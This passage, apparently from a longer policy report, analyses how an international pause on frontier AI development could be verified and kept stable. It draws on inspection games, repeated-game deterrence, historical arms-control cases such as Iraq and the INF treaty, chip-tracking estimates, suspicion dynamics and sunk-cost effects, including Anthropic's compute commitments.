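The left side is the share χ of strategic control Z that the country would recover, multiplied by its chance of surviving a race. The right side is the extra cost of developing instead of pausing, c − d, plus the added danger to everything else the country values, Y, as the risk of catastrophe rises from p₁ with one country advancing to p₂ with two. In the main example the left side is larger, so the threat to restart is credible. If the right side were larger, the country would stay paused even after finding a breach, so no amount of monitoring would deter a breach.

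Under the higher risks of the simulated scenario, the leader would not respond to a breach for about the first six months, and the shrinking window ends support for the pause at month 10.4. The agreement can therefore hold for little more than four months. In a milder version, where development at full speed carries a 25 percent risk, the leader's threat to respond is credible from the beginning. But the countries then gain so little from cooperating that, at the original price of monitoring, they support the pause for only a tenth of a month.

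### Inspectors have incentives too

In Gan's model, countries set and pay for the rate of monitoring before they decide whether to cheat. An inspector who decides each month whether to look may behave differently. Game theorists call this situation an inspection game. Dresher and Kuhn introduced such games in the early 1960s with US–Soviet arms control in mind, according to *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015).

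Arms control officials have often objected that these models assume a state might cheat on a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus (2004) replies in *Applications of Inspection Games* that showing compliance is a state's best choice requires working out what the state would get by cheating.

Suppose an inspector is responsible for checking whether Larkfield, the fictional developer, is keeping its pause. Each month Larkfield either complies or does forbidden work, and the inspector either visits or stays away. A visit always reveals forbidden work. Larkfield gains 1 if it cheats undetected and loses 4 if it is caught. The inspector loses 1 by visiting and 10 by missing a breach.

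| | Larkfield complies | Larkfield cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | Inspector −1, Larkfield 0 | Inspector −1, Larkfield −4 |
| Inspector stays away | Inspector 0, Larkfield 0 | Inspector −10, Larkfield 1 |

If the inspector visits one month in five, cheating earns Larkfield an average of 4/5 × 1 − 1/5 × 4 = 0, the same as complying. In Avenhaus's general version, a state complies if the chance of detection is above d / (b + d), where d is the gain from undetected cheating and b is the loss from being caught.

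Larkfield would still cheat in some months. If the inspector were sure that Larkfield was complying, it would stop visiting to save the cost, Larkfield would then cheat, and the inspector would start visiting again. In the only equilibrium, both act at random. The inspector is willing to do so when the cost of a visit equals the expected loss from staying away, which is 10 times the chance that Larkfield is cheating. Larkfield therefore cheats one month in ten, even though cheating earns it nothing on average.

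A harsher penalty would not make Larkfield cheat less, because the inspector would visit less often. If the penalty for being caught were 9 instead of 4, the inspector would visit only one month in ten. Halving the cost of a visit would reduce Larkfield's cheating to one month in twenty.

Avenhaus derives a similar result for ticket inspectors on Munich's public transport. The share of passengers who travel without a ticket equals the cost of checking a passenger divided by the fine, and does not depend on the fare. A larger fine does reduce cheating there, because the transport authority collects the money and so has more reason to check.

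The inspector can do better by making a binding announcement of how often it will visit. If Larkfield believes visits will come slightly more often than one month in five whatever happens, it does best to comply every month. The inspector then spends about 0.2 a month, compared with an expected cost of 1 in the random equilibrium. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this leadership. Gan's countries get the same benefit by paying for monitoring in advance. An inspectorate that has to justify its budget every year loses this benefit, because years without a violation make its visits look wasteful.

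The inspections also have to last as long as the pause. In Dresher's inspection game, an inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods to cover, and the other side can count them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) shows that in one version of this game, an inspector who can commit to a random schedule secures compliance until the inspections run out, after which the other side can cheat without risk.

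False accusations raise the amount of detection needed because they make compliance less rewarding. Suppose Larkfield has a 10 percent chance each month of being falsely accused, and would lose 2 if it were. It then loses an average of 0.2 a month when it complies, and the chance of catching a real breach has to rise from 20 to 24 percent to deter one.

Delay matters less in some of these models than in Gan's. Avenhaus also considers a violator whose gain grows steadily until an inspector finds the violation. Suppose Larkfield gains 1 for each month of forbidden work and loses 4 if caught. Cheating benefits Larkfield only if it goes unnoticed for more than four months. With one thorough inspection at the end of each year, Larkfield could gain up to 8 overall. Adding a reliable inspection in the middle of the year would reduce this to 2, and adding two evenly spaced ones instead would reduce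 it to zero. Rothenstein and Zamir, in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, likewise make the inspector's loss proportional to the delay before detection.

That reasonably describes a developer that gains a little revenue or experience each month, while Gan's window describes breakout, where a finding one day late recovers nothing.

### Repeated play and the breakout that ends it

Parties that deal with each other repeatedly may have another reason to cooperate. Suppose the two countries play Gan's game once a year and learn at the end of each year what the other did. Each pauses until the other cheats, then races for ever. A country that keeps the pause gets 2.5 every year, while one that cheats gets 3.2 that year and 1.0 every year after.

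The better choice depends on how much a country values next year's payoff compared with this year's, after allowing for the chance that there will be no next year. If it gives next year's payoff a weight of δ, keeping the pause is at least as good when

δ ≥ (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 0.32.

This fraction equals the detection threshold because the loss of future cooperation replaces the risk of being caught in time as the deterrent. Most governments probably value next year more than a third as much as this year, so on these figures cooperation should be easy, even though every breach succeeds for a year. Gan suggests that repeated renewals could make agreement easier, but does not solve a game that includes them.

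The argument works only if there is a later round in which to punish the cheat. If a breakout gives one country a decisive advantage, the rivalry ends and the loser cannot recover what it lost. A lead that keeps growing faster than the rival can close it is enough for this, even if the winner's power is not unlimited.

Suppose a successful cheat has some chance of keeping its payoff of 3.2 permanently, and otherwise returns to the race after one year. If that chance is one half, the pause is worth keeping only if the country gives next year at least 64 percent as much weight as this year. If the chance is above 68 percent, no amount of patience makes the pause worth keeping without some chance of timely detection. If success is always permanent, the country needs the same 32 percent chance of detection as in the single game, however much it cares about the future.

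A known end date also weakens the incentive that repetition creates to keep the pause. In the last year of a fixed-term pause, neither country has future cooperation to lose, so both cheat. Since both expect this, they have no future cooperation to protect in the year before, so they cheat then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Renewal at uncertain dates avoids this.

Repeated interaction still helps deter small breaches. A developer that secretly trains one slightly better model gains something, but its rivals can respond the following year. A pause can rely more on this deterrent if it takes many such breaches to reach a decisive lead, but nobody knows how many it would take in frontier AI.

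### Checks in near-real time

Faster detection leaves a cheat less time to build a lead. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, apply this to AI chips with a built-in security processor that could prove to outsiders what the chips had been used for. They compare two kinds of agreement. In one, the chips only supply proof, and states retaliate if another state breaks the rules or stops providing proof. In the other, the chips themselves block forbidden computations.

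Aarne and Petrie expect an agreement based on proof of compliance to be more stable, in most cases, than one that physically blocks violations. If a state breaks the proof-based agreement, its rival can abandon the limits immediately. If a state secretly defeats the physical controls on its own chips, a rival whose chips are still restricted may need time to remove the controls, and the cheating state's lead grows in the meantime.

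The main exception is a breach so powerful that even a short head start would be decisive. Aarne and Petrie argue that, with checks in near-real time, a state would have to complete such a breach extremely quickly, perhaps within hours, which they do not currently find plausible. Their argument applies to chips that the system covers. For other chips, they rely on registries, oversight of manufacturing and intelligence agencies, which may take much longer to find a violation.

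They also give a simple condition for stability. Cooperation is worth 1, and both losing the race and a catastrophe are worth zero. A state has no reason to cheat if

U × (1 − P) × W < 1,

where U is the value of winning the race, P is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and W is the chance that the first state to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. If U is 1.5 and P is 10 percent, the agreement is stable as long as W is below 74 percent. Aarne and Petrie think rapid detection could keep it below that, because a cheat whom the rival notices at once has hardly any head start and wins about half the time.

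They acknowledge that the result depends heavily on the value of winning. If U is 2 and P is still 10 percent, W has to stay below 56 percent, which leaves little room for delay in detection. If U is 3, a state that cheats and is caught immediately still expects 3 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.35, more than it gets from cooperating. Faster checks cannot help then, because both states would rather race than pause even if neither had a head start.

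## Why parties resist inspection and how suspicion undoes a pause

More reliable checks would deter more cheating, yet states have often refused inspections they could easily afford. In Gan's two-country example, the only drawback of monitoring is the resources it uses. But a state that admits inspectors also gives away information, some of which may help a rival defeat it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this risk is the main obstacle to arms control.

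The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, although rivals could save much of that money by agreeing on the same balance of power. Coe and Vaynman think the fear of secret cheating explains too little of their failure to agree, because a state that wants to prove its compliance can open its territory to inspectors. They therefore ask why states so rarely do so.

### A floor and a ceiling for openness

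In their model, one state might arm and another might monitor it. In each round, the monitoring state either takes a costly action, such as war, sanctions or building up its own forces, or offers the other state terms. The other state decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the terms. If it accepts, it can still invest secretly in arms. If the investment succeeds, it becomes known at once and the arming state can demand better terms. If it fails, the monitoring state may still detect the attempt, and is more likely to if the other state has opened itself to monitoring.

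A deal saves both states the cost of arming and conflict. The monitoring state can use this saving, S, to reward the other for complying, and can withdraw the reward if it finds a breach. Leaving out the discount that both states apply to later rounds, the other state complies if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret investment succeeds within a round, τ is the chance that the rival detects one that has not yet succeeded, and k is the cost of investing. G is what the state gains by acquiring the arms, compared with being caught and punished. The left side is the reward the state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

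Suppose, for illustration, that S is 10, G is 60, k is 1 and λ is 10 percent. The state complies if the chance of detection is at least 44 percent. If λ is 15 percent, the minimum rises to 76 percent. A state with more expertise in the forbidden technology therefore has to accept closer monitoring. Coe and Vaynman make this point about nuclear weapons.

If spies and satellites can detect violations well enough, the states can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise the state under suspicion has to give inspectors enough access to reveal a secret arms programme. That access may also reveal weak defences, and so raise what the monitoring state would gain from an attack or an arms race. A deal must give the monitoring state at least that much, and the other state at least what it could get by shutting the inspectors out and arming openly. If these two amounts add up to more than there is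 to divide, no terms will satisfy both states.

In the example above, inspectors need a 44 percent chance of detection. Suppose visits to civilian sites alone would give them 30 percent, which is too low to reassure the monitoring state. Adding visits to military bases would raise the chance to 50 percent, but would also reveal so much about air defences that the monitoring state would rather attack than keep any deal the other could offer. If all access that gives inspectors at least a 44 percent chance also reveals this much, the states will arm, although both would prefer a deal.

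Without this side effect, Coe and Vaynman find that a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. Under perfect monitoring, a state that cheats gets no further ahead than it would have without a deal. But in Gan's example, monitoring can cost more than the pause is worth. The results differ partly because Coe and Vaynman leave out the budget for inspections, which they consider negligible compared with the cost of conflict. They also assume that a state can always open itself up enough to make cheating visible.

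The gap between the least access inspectors need and the most a state will accept depends on the technology and on the state. Inspectors need more access if the forbidden work is small, quick or similar to permitted work. A ban on producing the material for nuclear weapons requires visits to a few large plants, while a ban on turning that material into weapons might require visits to many military bases. Inspections also reveal more in a country with a secretive government and military-owned sites than in one with a free press and civilian-owned sites.

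### Iraq after its banned programmes had ended

After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors worked to rid Iraq of its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes. Iraq had suspended these programmes by 1996, but it planned to resume them once sanctions ended and continued to obstruct some inspections. The United States invaded in 2003, and Coe and Vaynman attribute its pressure on Iraq throughout this period largely to its aim of ending these programmes.

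The United States had good reasons for its distrust. Iraq had possessed biological and chemical weapons and had come very close to building a nuclear one, and it kept the experts who could restart the work. Before the war it had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme. For years afterwards it concealed parts of that programme and most of its biological one, and outsiders discovered them only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing such weapons, but they based this almost entirely on presumption. They knew Iraq was good at hiding its programmes, so the lack of direct evidence did not reassure them.

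Intrusive enough inspections could have settled whether Iraq had active weapons programmes. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group investigated the programmes at modest cost, even during an insurgency. But inspections on that scale would have endangered Saddam, because the United States was also covertly helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

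The sites that inspectors most needed to see were also the most dangerous for Saddam to open, and Iraq obstructed inspectors almost exclusively at such sites. His palaces were large enough to hide serious weapons work, but he lived in them, and a visit could reveal how his guards protected him. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime.

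Senior American officials took these refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts suggested that Iraq might be protecting the regime. After the war, many people came to believe that Saddam had wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons. Coe and Vaynman reject this explanation, citing work by Gregory Koblentz, who found no evidence for it and a good deal against it.

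Coe and Vaynman also argue that, without the danger to the regime, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections and there would have been no war. This is harder to establish. Iraq meant to resume its programmes, so the inspections would have had to continue indefinitely. Saddam could also have doubted that full compliance would save him from a government that was trying to remove him. The evidence about the refusals themselves is stronger. In the early 1990s Iraq was hiding banned work, and later it was mainly protecting Saddam, but inspectors who were turned away could not easily tell the difference.

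### Inspections that states refused and accepted

A state may also refuse inspection to hide its weakness. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it. They failed to limit air and land forces, partly because factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to military ones. Inspectors had successfully monitored such limits in Germany after the First World War, but Britain did not want inspectors at home. The Admiralty warned that they might reveal dangerously low stocks of war material, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Such a discovery would have given France reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

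Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that reveal enough to satisfy one side without exposing more than the other will accept. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles by letting inspectors go almost anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they could not accept such visits to their own sites either. The 1987 treaty allowed narrower inspections. For one Soviet missile factory, American designers developed a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they judged that the inspections would reveal enough.

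Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspectorate could do the same job by reporting only whether a state had complied. Both sides would have to trust it to report what it found and to keep everything else secret. After the CIA penetrated the inspection teams in Iraq, a state might reasonably doubt that inspectors would keep its secrets.

### When permitted and forbidden work look alike

Good inspection design has a limited effect if the technology itself is hard to inspect. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examine 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, nearly all of which also have civilian uses. They ask how easily an observer can tell the military uses from the civilian ones, which affects how much monitoring a treaty needs. They also ask how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use each technology, because inspectors of a widely used technology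 may learn secrets unrelated to the treaty.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Few obstacles: long-range missiles from the 1970s | Inspections reveal too much, but states may not need them: warships |
| Military use hard to recognise | States need intrusive inspections, but can accept them: nuclear technology | Inspections are both necessary and dangerous: drones, cyber weapons, satellites since the 1970s |

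Nuclear plants can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs. Yet many states let inspectors into them, because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. In 1967, West Germany worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets. But German officials also saw that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would reduce the Soviet incentive to attack.

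Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination in the table a "dead zone" for arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban weapons that destroy satellites. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, so Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. Inspections might have shown what a spacecraft was for, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that the information disclosed by inspections could create an unacceptable risk. Of the five technologies in this zone, only biotechnology became the subject of a treaty, and that treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, has had major problems with verification.

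Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone. An observer might need to see an AI system's inner workings to tell whether it is military or civilian, and states would fear that such access could expose other weapons and commercial products. This prediction extrapolates from their data, which exclude both components, such as microprocessors, and technologies that only improve other weapons. They also write about controls on military uses, whereas a pause may stop all frontier development, including civilian work.

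The people who draft a pause can make cheating easier to recognise. For instance, they can let companies serve customers but ban safety research, which looks more like the forbidden work. They have less influence over how much an inspection reveals. A data centre may both serve customers and run experiments, so an inspector who checks its work might see customers' data and the methods behind a company's lead. If the armed forces also use the data centre, military secrets are at risk too.

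An honest developer therefore has something to lose from inspection. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that an automated reviewer could read a company's code and report only whether it breaks the rules, much as the sensor at the missile factory would have checked a single fact. Developers could then accept closer inspection, but inspectors would still have to be sure that the reviewer was given all the relevant code and that nobody had tricked it.

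As another way out, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of which systems they possess. They acknowledge that states could then respond to a violation only after the damage. This might be acceptable for some military uses, but it would defeat the purpose of a pause meant to prevent anyone from building a catastrophically dangerous system.

### What AI verification could see

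Coe and Vaynman's assumption that a state can always open itself far enough to inspection is doubtful for AI. A state can show inspectors every data centre it has declared, but it cannot easily prove that it has no others. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international verification and divides inspectors' work into three tasks: ensuring that monitored chips do only permitted work, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared.

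Koopmanschap and Barten consider the first part technically achievable. Inspectors could run several independent checks on a declared site and have it switched off if too much doubt remained, though this would also end any permitted work there. They are also optimistic about new chips, because only a handful of companies can make the most advanced ones. Undeclared chips are the weak point. Inspectors can detect most large data centres if the owners do not try to hide them, but smaller ones are much harder to find. If an owner does try to hide a data centre, inspectors cannot be fully confident of ruling out even a fairly large one.

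These conclusions come mainly from public information. The estimate of how small a facility must be to escape detection rests on a single study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out legal and commercial objections to inspection that might stop a government from using a method that works.

Strict agreements require inspectors to find smaller facilities. In 2025, Scher and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, published a draft treaty to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². Three other drafts that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set their bans ten to a thousand times higher. The MIRI draft would also monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s,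 a common type of AI chip. A looser ban lets developers go further, but violators would need larger facilities, which are easier to find.

The MIRI draft restricts research as well as chips because better algorithms can make up for a limit on compute. Companies could keep offering their existing models but would have to stop research that advances the frontier. In the 2026 paper, Scher examines 28 ways to verify or support such restrictions and finds that their effectiveness would vary widely. About half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models needed no more than a handful of chips to develop, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every experiment of that size.

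Research restrictions would still be useful. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more compute, and inspectors could keep it from using the monitored data centres. Few people can advance the frontier, perhaps tens of thousands. Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut effort on such research to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative.

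Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best means of finding secret projects, but AI could make both less effective. A secret project now needs chips and researchers, and any of the researchers might talk. If AI systems learn to do most of the research, a project may need only the chips. Scher considers undeclared data centres the hardest problem, and thinks it would be worse if states signed an agreement only after AI could do most of the research.

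### Whether a hidden project could keep up

The AI Futures Project is more confident. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it describes as a recommendation, not a prediction, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox write in a summary of the plan that about 99 percent of the compute relevant to AI is in large data centres that states could declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open projects.

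*Introducing Plan A*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says the two countries would find the chips by looking for the largest data centres, which are hard to hide, and tracing the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5 percent of existing chips. The countries would then move the chips to licensed sites open to each other's auditors. The essay gives one or two years as the expected time to prepare the monitoring technology, and its author has recommended grants to organisations working on it.

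Koopmanschap and Barten report that public data accounts for fewer chips. The research organisation Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave around a million chips, or 5 percent, unaccounted for. A government with access to sales records should do better, so this does not refute the estimate of 98.5 percent. However, identifying a chip's owner does not establish its location.

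Even on the higher estimate, 1.5 percent of 20.2 million chips is about 300,000. A project with all of them would have one sixty-fifth of everyone else's combined compute. If compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, the project would have about as much as the whole world had three years earlier.

Whether this is enough depends on whether the open projects keep advancing. If they do, even under limits, a secret project with such a small share would probably fall further behind. In a complete pause, they stay at the level they have already reached, and the secret project only has to go beyond it. The claim that a hidden project could not keep pace is therefore a better argument for a controlled slowdown than for a long halt. It still has some force in a halt, because the open projects could restart with far more compute once they discovered the breach.

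A much more efficient algorithm would weaken the claim further. One participant in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement asked what would keep the agreement stable if both governments knew how to build superintelligence with little compute. Each could then run such systems without the other's knowledge. The participant's one possible answer was that both governments might fear the technology too much to run it, even if the other could. But that would require much more fear than signing a verified agreement does.

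### When suspicion alone is enough

A pause can also fail if one party comes to believe, rightly or wrongly, that the other is cheating. The fictional developer Orrin would rather keep a common pause than win in secret. With the assurance-game payoffs taken earlier from Gan's example, Orrin gets 2.5 from a common pause and 2.2 from advancing secretly while Larkfield waits. But if Larkfield is advancing, Orrin gets 1.0 by advancing too and only 0.4 by waiting. These payoffs, and the probabilities that follow, are illustrative, not estimates for any real developer.

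If Orrin thinks Larkfield is cheating with probability q, pausing is worth 2.5(1 − q) + 0.4q on average, and advancing in secret is worth 2.2(1 − q) + 1.0q. The two are equal when q is one third. Above that, Orrin does better by advancing, although it would have kept the pause if it had trusted Larkfield. Deterrence alone does not solve this problem. It depends on how likely Larkfield thinks it is to be caught, and Orrin has to judge from outside whether Larkfield has been deterred.

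Suspicion also gives Orrin a reason to hide what it does. If it restarts openly, an honest Larkfield will restart too, and Orrin will get 1.0 whatever Larkfield was doing before. Waiting is worth more than that until Orrin's suspicion, q, exceeds about 71 percent. When q is between 33 and 71 percent, Orrin prefers advancing in secret to waiting, and waiting to restarting openly. It may therefore have signed the agreement sincerely and still break it in secret out of fear.

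Monitoring of Orrin makes this less likely. Suppose that Larkfield is keeping the pause and has a 32 percent chance of discovering Orrin's secret programme in time to restart. The programme would then be worth about 1.8 to Orrin instead of 2.2, and Orrin would start it only if its suspicion exceeded 53 percent. Each party therefore has a reason to accept checks on itself, since they make a secret programme less attractive whether the motive is fear or greed.

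Monitoring of Larkfield can reduce Orrin's suspicion, but only slowly. Suppose Orrin begins with a 40 percent suspicion that Larkfield has been cheating since the first day. Monitors would find such a programme at an average rate of 0.0319 findings a month, which is just enough to deter a breakout in Gan's main example. The chance that they would miss it for 12 months is e^(−0.0319 × 12), or about 68 percent. If they have found nothing by then, Orrin's suspicion should fall to

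(0.4 × 0.68) / (0.4 × 0.68 + 0.6) ≈ 0.31.

A year without a finding reduces the suspicion from 40 percent to 31 percent, but it stays above one third for the first nine months, and during that time Orrin would do better to advance in secret. If the suspicion had started at 60 percent, the same monitoring would take 34 months to bring it below one third. In Gan's example, a rate of 0.19 findings a month limits successful breakouts to 10 percent over a year. At that rate, a 40 percent suspicion would fall below one third in about six weeks. Monitoring that is just good enough to deter a rival may therefore be too weak to reassure anyone.

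The calculation also assumes that Orrin knows how good the monitors are. If Orrin thinks they would miss almost any secret programme, it learns very little when they find none. The American agencies that assessed Iraq were in roughly this position. If Larkfield could start cheating at any time, months without a finding would also reassure Orrin less than they do here.

A refusal can raise suspicion much faster than silence lowers it. Suppose Orrin's suspicion is 25 percent when Larkfield refuses to let inspectors see part of its code. A cheat would certainly refuse. If Orrin thinks an honest developer with trade secrets would also refuse 70 percent of the time, its suspicion should rise only to 32 percent, and it keeps the pause. If it thinks an honest developer would refuse only 10 percent of the time, its suspicion rises to 77 percent, high enough for it to restart work, even openly. Larkfield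 may have kept every term of the pause in either case.

Improvements in Larkfield's models could cause a similar misunderstanding. Scher proposes that outside evaluators look for unexplained gains in capability, but warns that such tests can only show a need for further investigation. To show that a gain came from permitted work, Larkfield might have to reveal the methods it most wants to keep from Orrin.

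## Money already spent and the cost of idle equipment

A developer that trusts its rivals and welcomes inspectors may still find a pause expensive, because it has already bought chips, signed contracts and hired researchers. People often use "sunk investment" to cover several reasons to continue, not all of them sound. Past spending makes the remaining work cheaper to finish, which is a good reason to finish it. Suppliers still expect payment for equipment that stands idle, so the developer can reasonably count idle equipment as a loss. Its managers may also not want to abandon something they have paid for, but the money already spent is not in itself a good reason to carry on.

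### How past spending makes breakout cheaper

A sunk cost is money or effort already spent that no later decision can recover. Suppose a project costs 100 and will be worth 60. Nobody should start it, because it would lose 40. But a developer that has already spent 80 and needs only 20 more should finish, because it gets 60 for that 20. It loses 40 overall, instead of the 80 it would lose by stopping. The 80 matters only because it reduced the remaining cost to 20. If the work turned out to be useless and the developer had to spend the full 100 again, it should stop.

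In Gan's two-country example, development costs 0.8. Suppose each country has already paid 0.5 before the pause and could use what it bought in a secret programme. Each country then has only 0.3 left to pay, so breakout and an open race are each worth 0.5 more than in the original example.

| | Nothing paid in advance | 0.5 paid in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Unanswered breakout | 3.2 | 3.7 |
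| Open race | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Waiting while the rival advances | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Chance of timely detection needed to deter | 32% | 55% |
| Findings a month needed to deter, with a 12-month window | 0.032 | 0.066 |
| Most findings a month each country will pay for | 0.056 | 0.037 |

An undetected breakout now gains a country 1.2 instead of 0.7, and a country that is caught loses 1.0 instead of 1.5. The chance of timely detection that deters it is therefore

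p = (3.7 − 2.5) / (3.7 − 1.5) = 1.2 / 2.2 ≈ 0.55.

Every further 0.1 paid in advance raises the threshold by about 4.5 percentage points. If a country had paid the whole 0.8, the threshold would be 68 percent.

In the last two rows of the table, the pause fails on the first day. Monitors need to work twice as hard, but each country is willing to pay for less monitoring because it has less to lose from a race. At Gan's price for monitoring, the pause fails immediately once each country has spent about 0.24, or 30 percent of the cost of development. Halving that price would let the pause begin, but the follower's window would become too short within six months, instead of after almost 32.

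One country's spending is enough to cause this. If only the leader has paid 0.5, monitors still need 0.066 findings a month to deter the leader. The follower could offer to pay part of the leader's share, but the two countries' combined bill would be about 3.5, which is more than the 2.5 they gain together from the pause.

Past spending makes the threat to restart more credible, because a rival that discovers a breach has less left to pay too. If it has already paid 0.5, it would restart at any catastrophe risk up to 70 percent, instead of 53 percent. Money spent on monitoring doesn't have this effect because, as Gan notes, it is already sunk when a country decides how to respond, and it makes neither restarting nor waiting cheaper.

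Past purchases make a secret programme much cheaper only if the country can use them without being noticed. A data centre does little to lower the cost if inspectors are watching it. Past research can still help, because the people who did it still know what they learned.

### Carrying on because the money has gone

The countries in Gan's example are right to count only future costs. Psychologists have studied a less defensible habit called escalation of commitment, in which people put more into a failing course of action because they have already invested in it.

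In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) asked 240 business students to play a company's financial officer. Half of them chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research, and the rest learned that a predecessor had chosen. Staw then told some students that the chosen division had done well and others that it had done badly, and asked how much of another $20 million it should get. Students who had picked a division that did badly gave it an average of about $13 million, while the averages in the other three groups were between about $8 million and $9.5 million. The earlier spending was the same in every group, so the difference came from being responsible for a choice that had gone wrong.

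In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) tested whether money already spent affects the decision to spend more. They asked people to imagine running a company that could spend its last $1 million of research money on an aircraft invisible to radar, although a competitor had just brought out a better one. When told that the company had already spent $9 million and the project was 90 percent complete, 41 of 48 people chose to finish it. When the question mentioned no earlier spending, only 10 of 60 chose to spend the $1 million.

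They also ran an experiment with real money, giving some buyers of $15 season tickets at a university theatre an unexpected discount of $2 or $7. In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price went to 4.1 plays on average, and those with a discount went to about 3.3. The difference faded in the second half.

The aircraft question mixes money spent with progress made. Conlon and Garland (1993) separated the two in *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions* and found that people responded mainly to how complete the project was. Some apparent escalation may therefore come from people roughly applying the sensible rule about the cost of finishing.

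The sunk-cost effect replicates, but it is modest. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, asked more than 6,000 people in 36 samples whether they would go to a football match on a freezing day. Those who imagined having paid for the ticket were about 0.3 of a standard deviation more inclined to go than those who imagined getting it free.

Boards and ministries decide in groups, take advice and handle much larger sums, so these results may not apply to them. The best evidence of a similar effect in organisations comes from banks. In *Escalation at the Credit Window*, Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that banks recognised and wrote off more bad loans after senior managers had left. This fits Staw's result about responsibility, although new managers also have a selfish reason to admit losses early, while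 they can still blame their predecessors.

The evidence on governments comes mostly from case studies. Ross and Staw (1986), in *Expo 86*, described how British Columbia continued with a world's fair while its expected loss grew from 6 million to more than 300 million Canadian dollars. They chose the fair as an example of escalation, so it is not evidence of how often governments behave this way. The province also had political reasons to continue.

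Participants in these studies also had to choose between finishing a project and giving it up, whereas a pause may only postpone it, which should feel less like waste. They could continue without deceiving anyone. The experiments are therefore much better evidence of reluctance to stop than of willingness to cheat.

Even a slight reluctance to stop could matter when the decision is close. Suppose a government that has already paid 0.5 regards stopping as a further loss of 0.3. The pause is then worth 2.2 to it instead of 2.5, and the chance of detection needed to deter it from continuing in secret rises from 55 to 68 percent.

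### Bills for compute that stands idle

AI companies buy much of their compute years in advance. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report of September 2026, drew on the confidential prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale. Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners. The five largest were:

| Partner | Amount | Can Anthropic get out of it? |
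|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in equipment leases | Only in case of default |
| Google | At least $111.1 billion by July 2033 | No: it must pay any shortfall |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | No: similar terms |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion through 2029 | Largely, with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion by May 2033 | Only if Microsoft commits a serious breach |

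The contracts with Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft come to about $414 billion. That matches Anthropic's statement that, for about 80 percent of the total, it either cannot cancel or must pay regardless of use.

The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* gives a similar figure. It is an estimate of the most that Anthropic's agreements over the eleven months to August 2026 could be worth, not the amount Anthropic had spent.

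The total has since grown. Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 10 November. The filing disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Some payments run to 2045, so the figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ones. About half falls due by the end of 2030, and Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in contracts without fixed dollar amounts.

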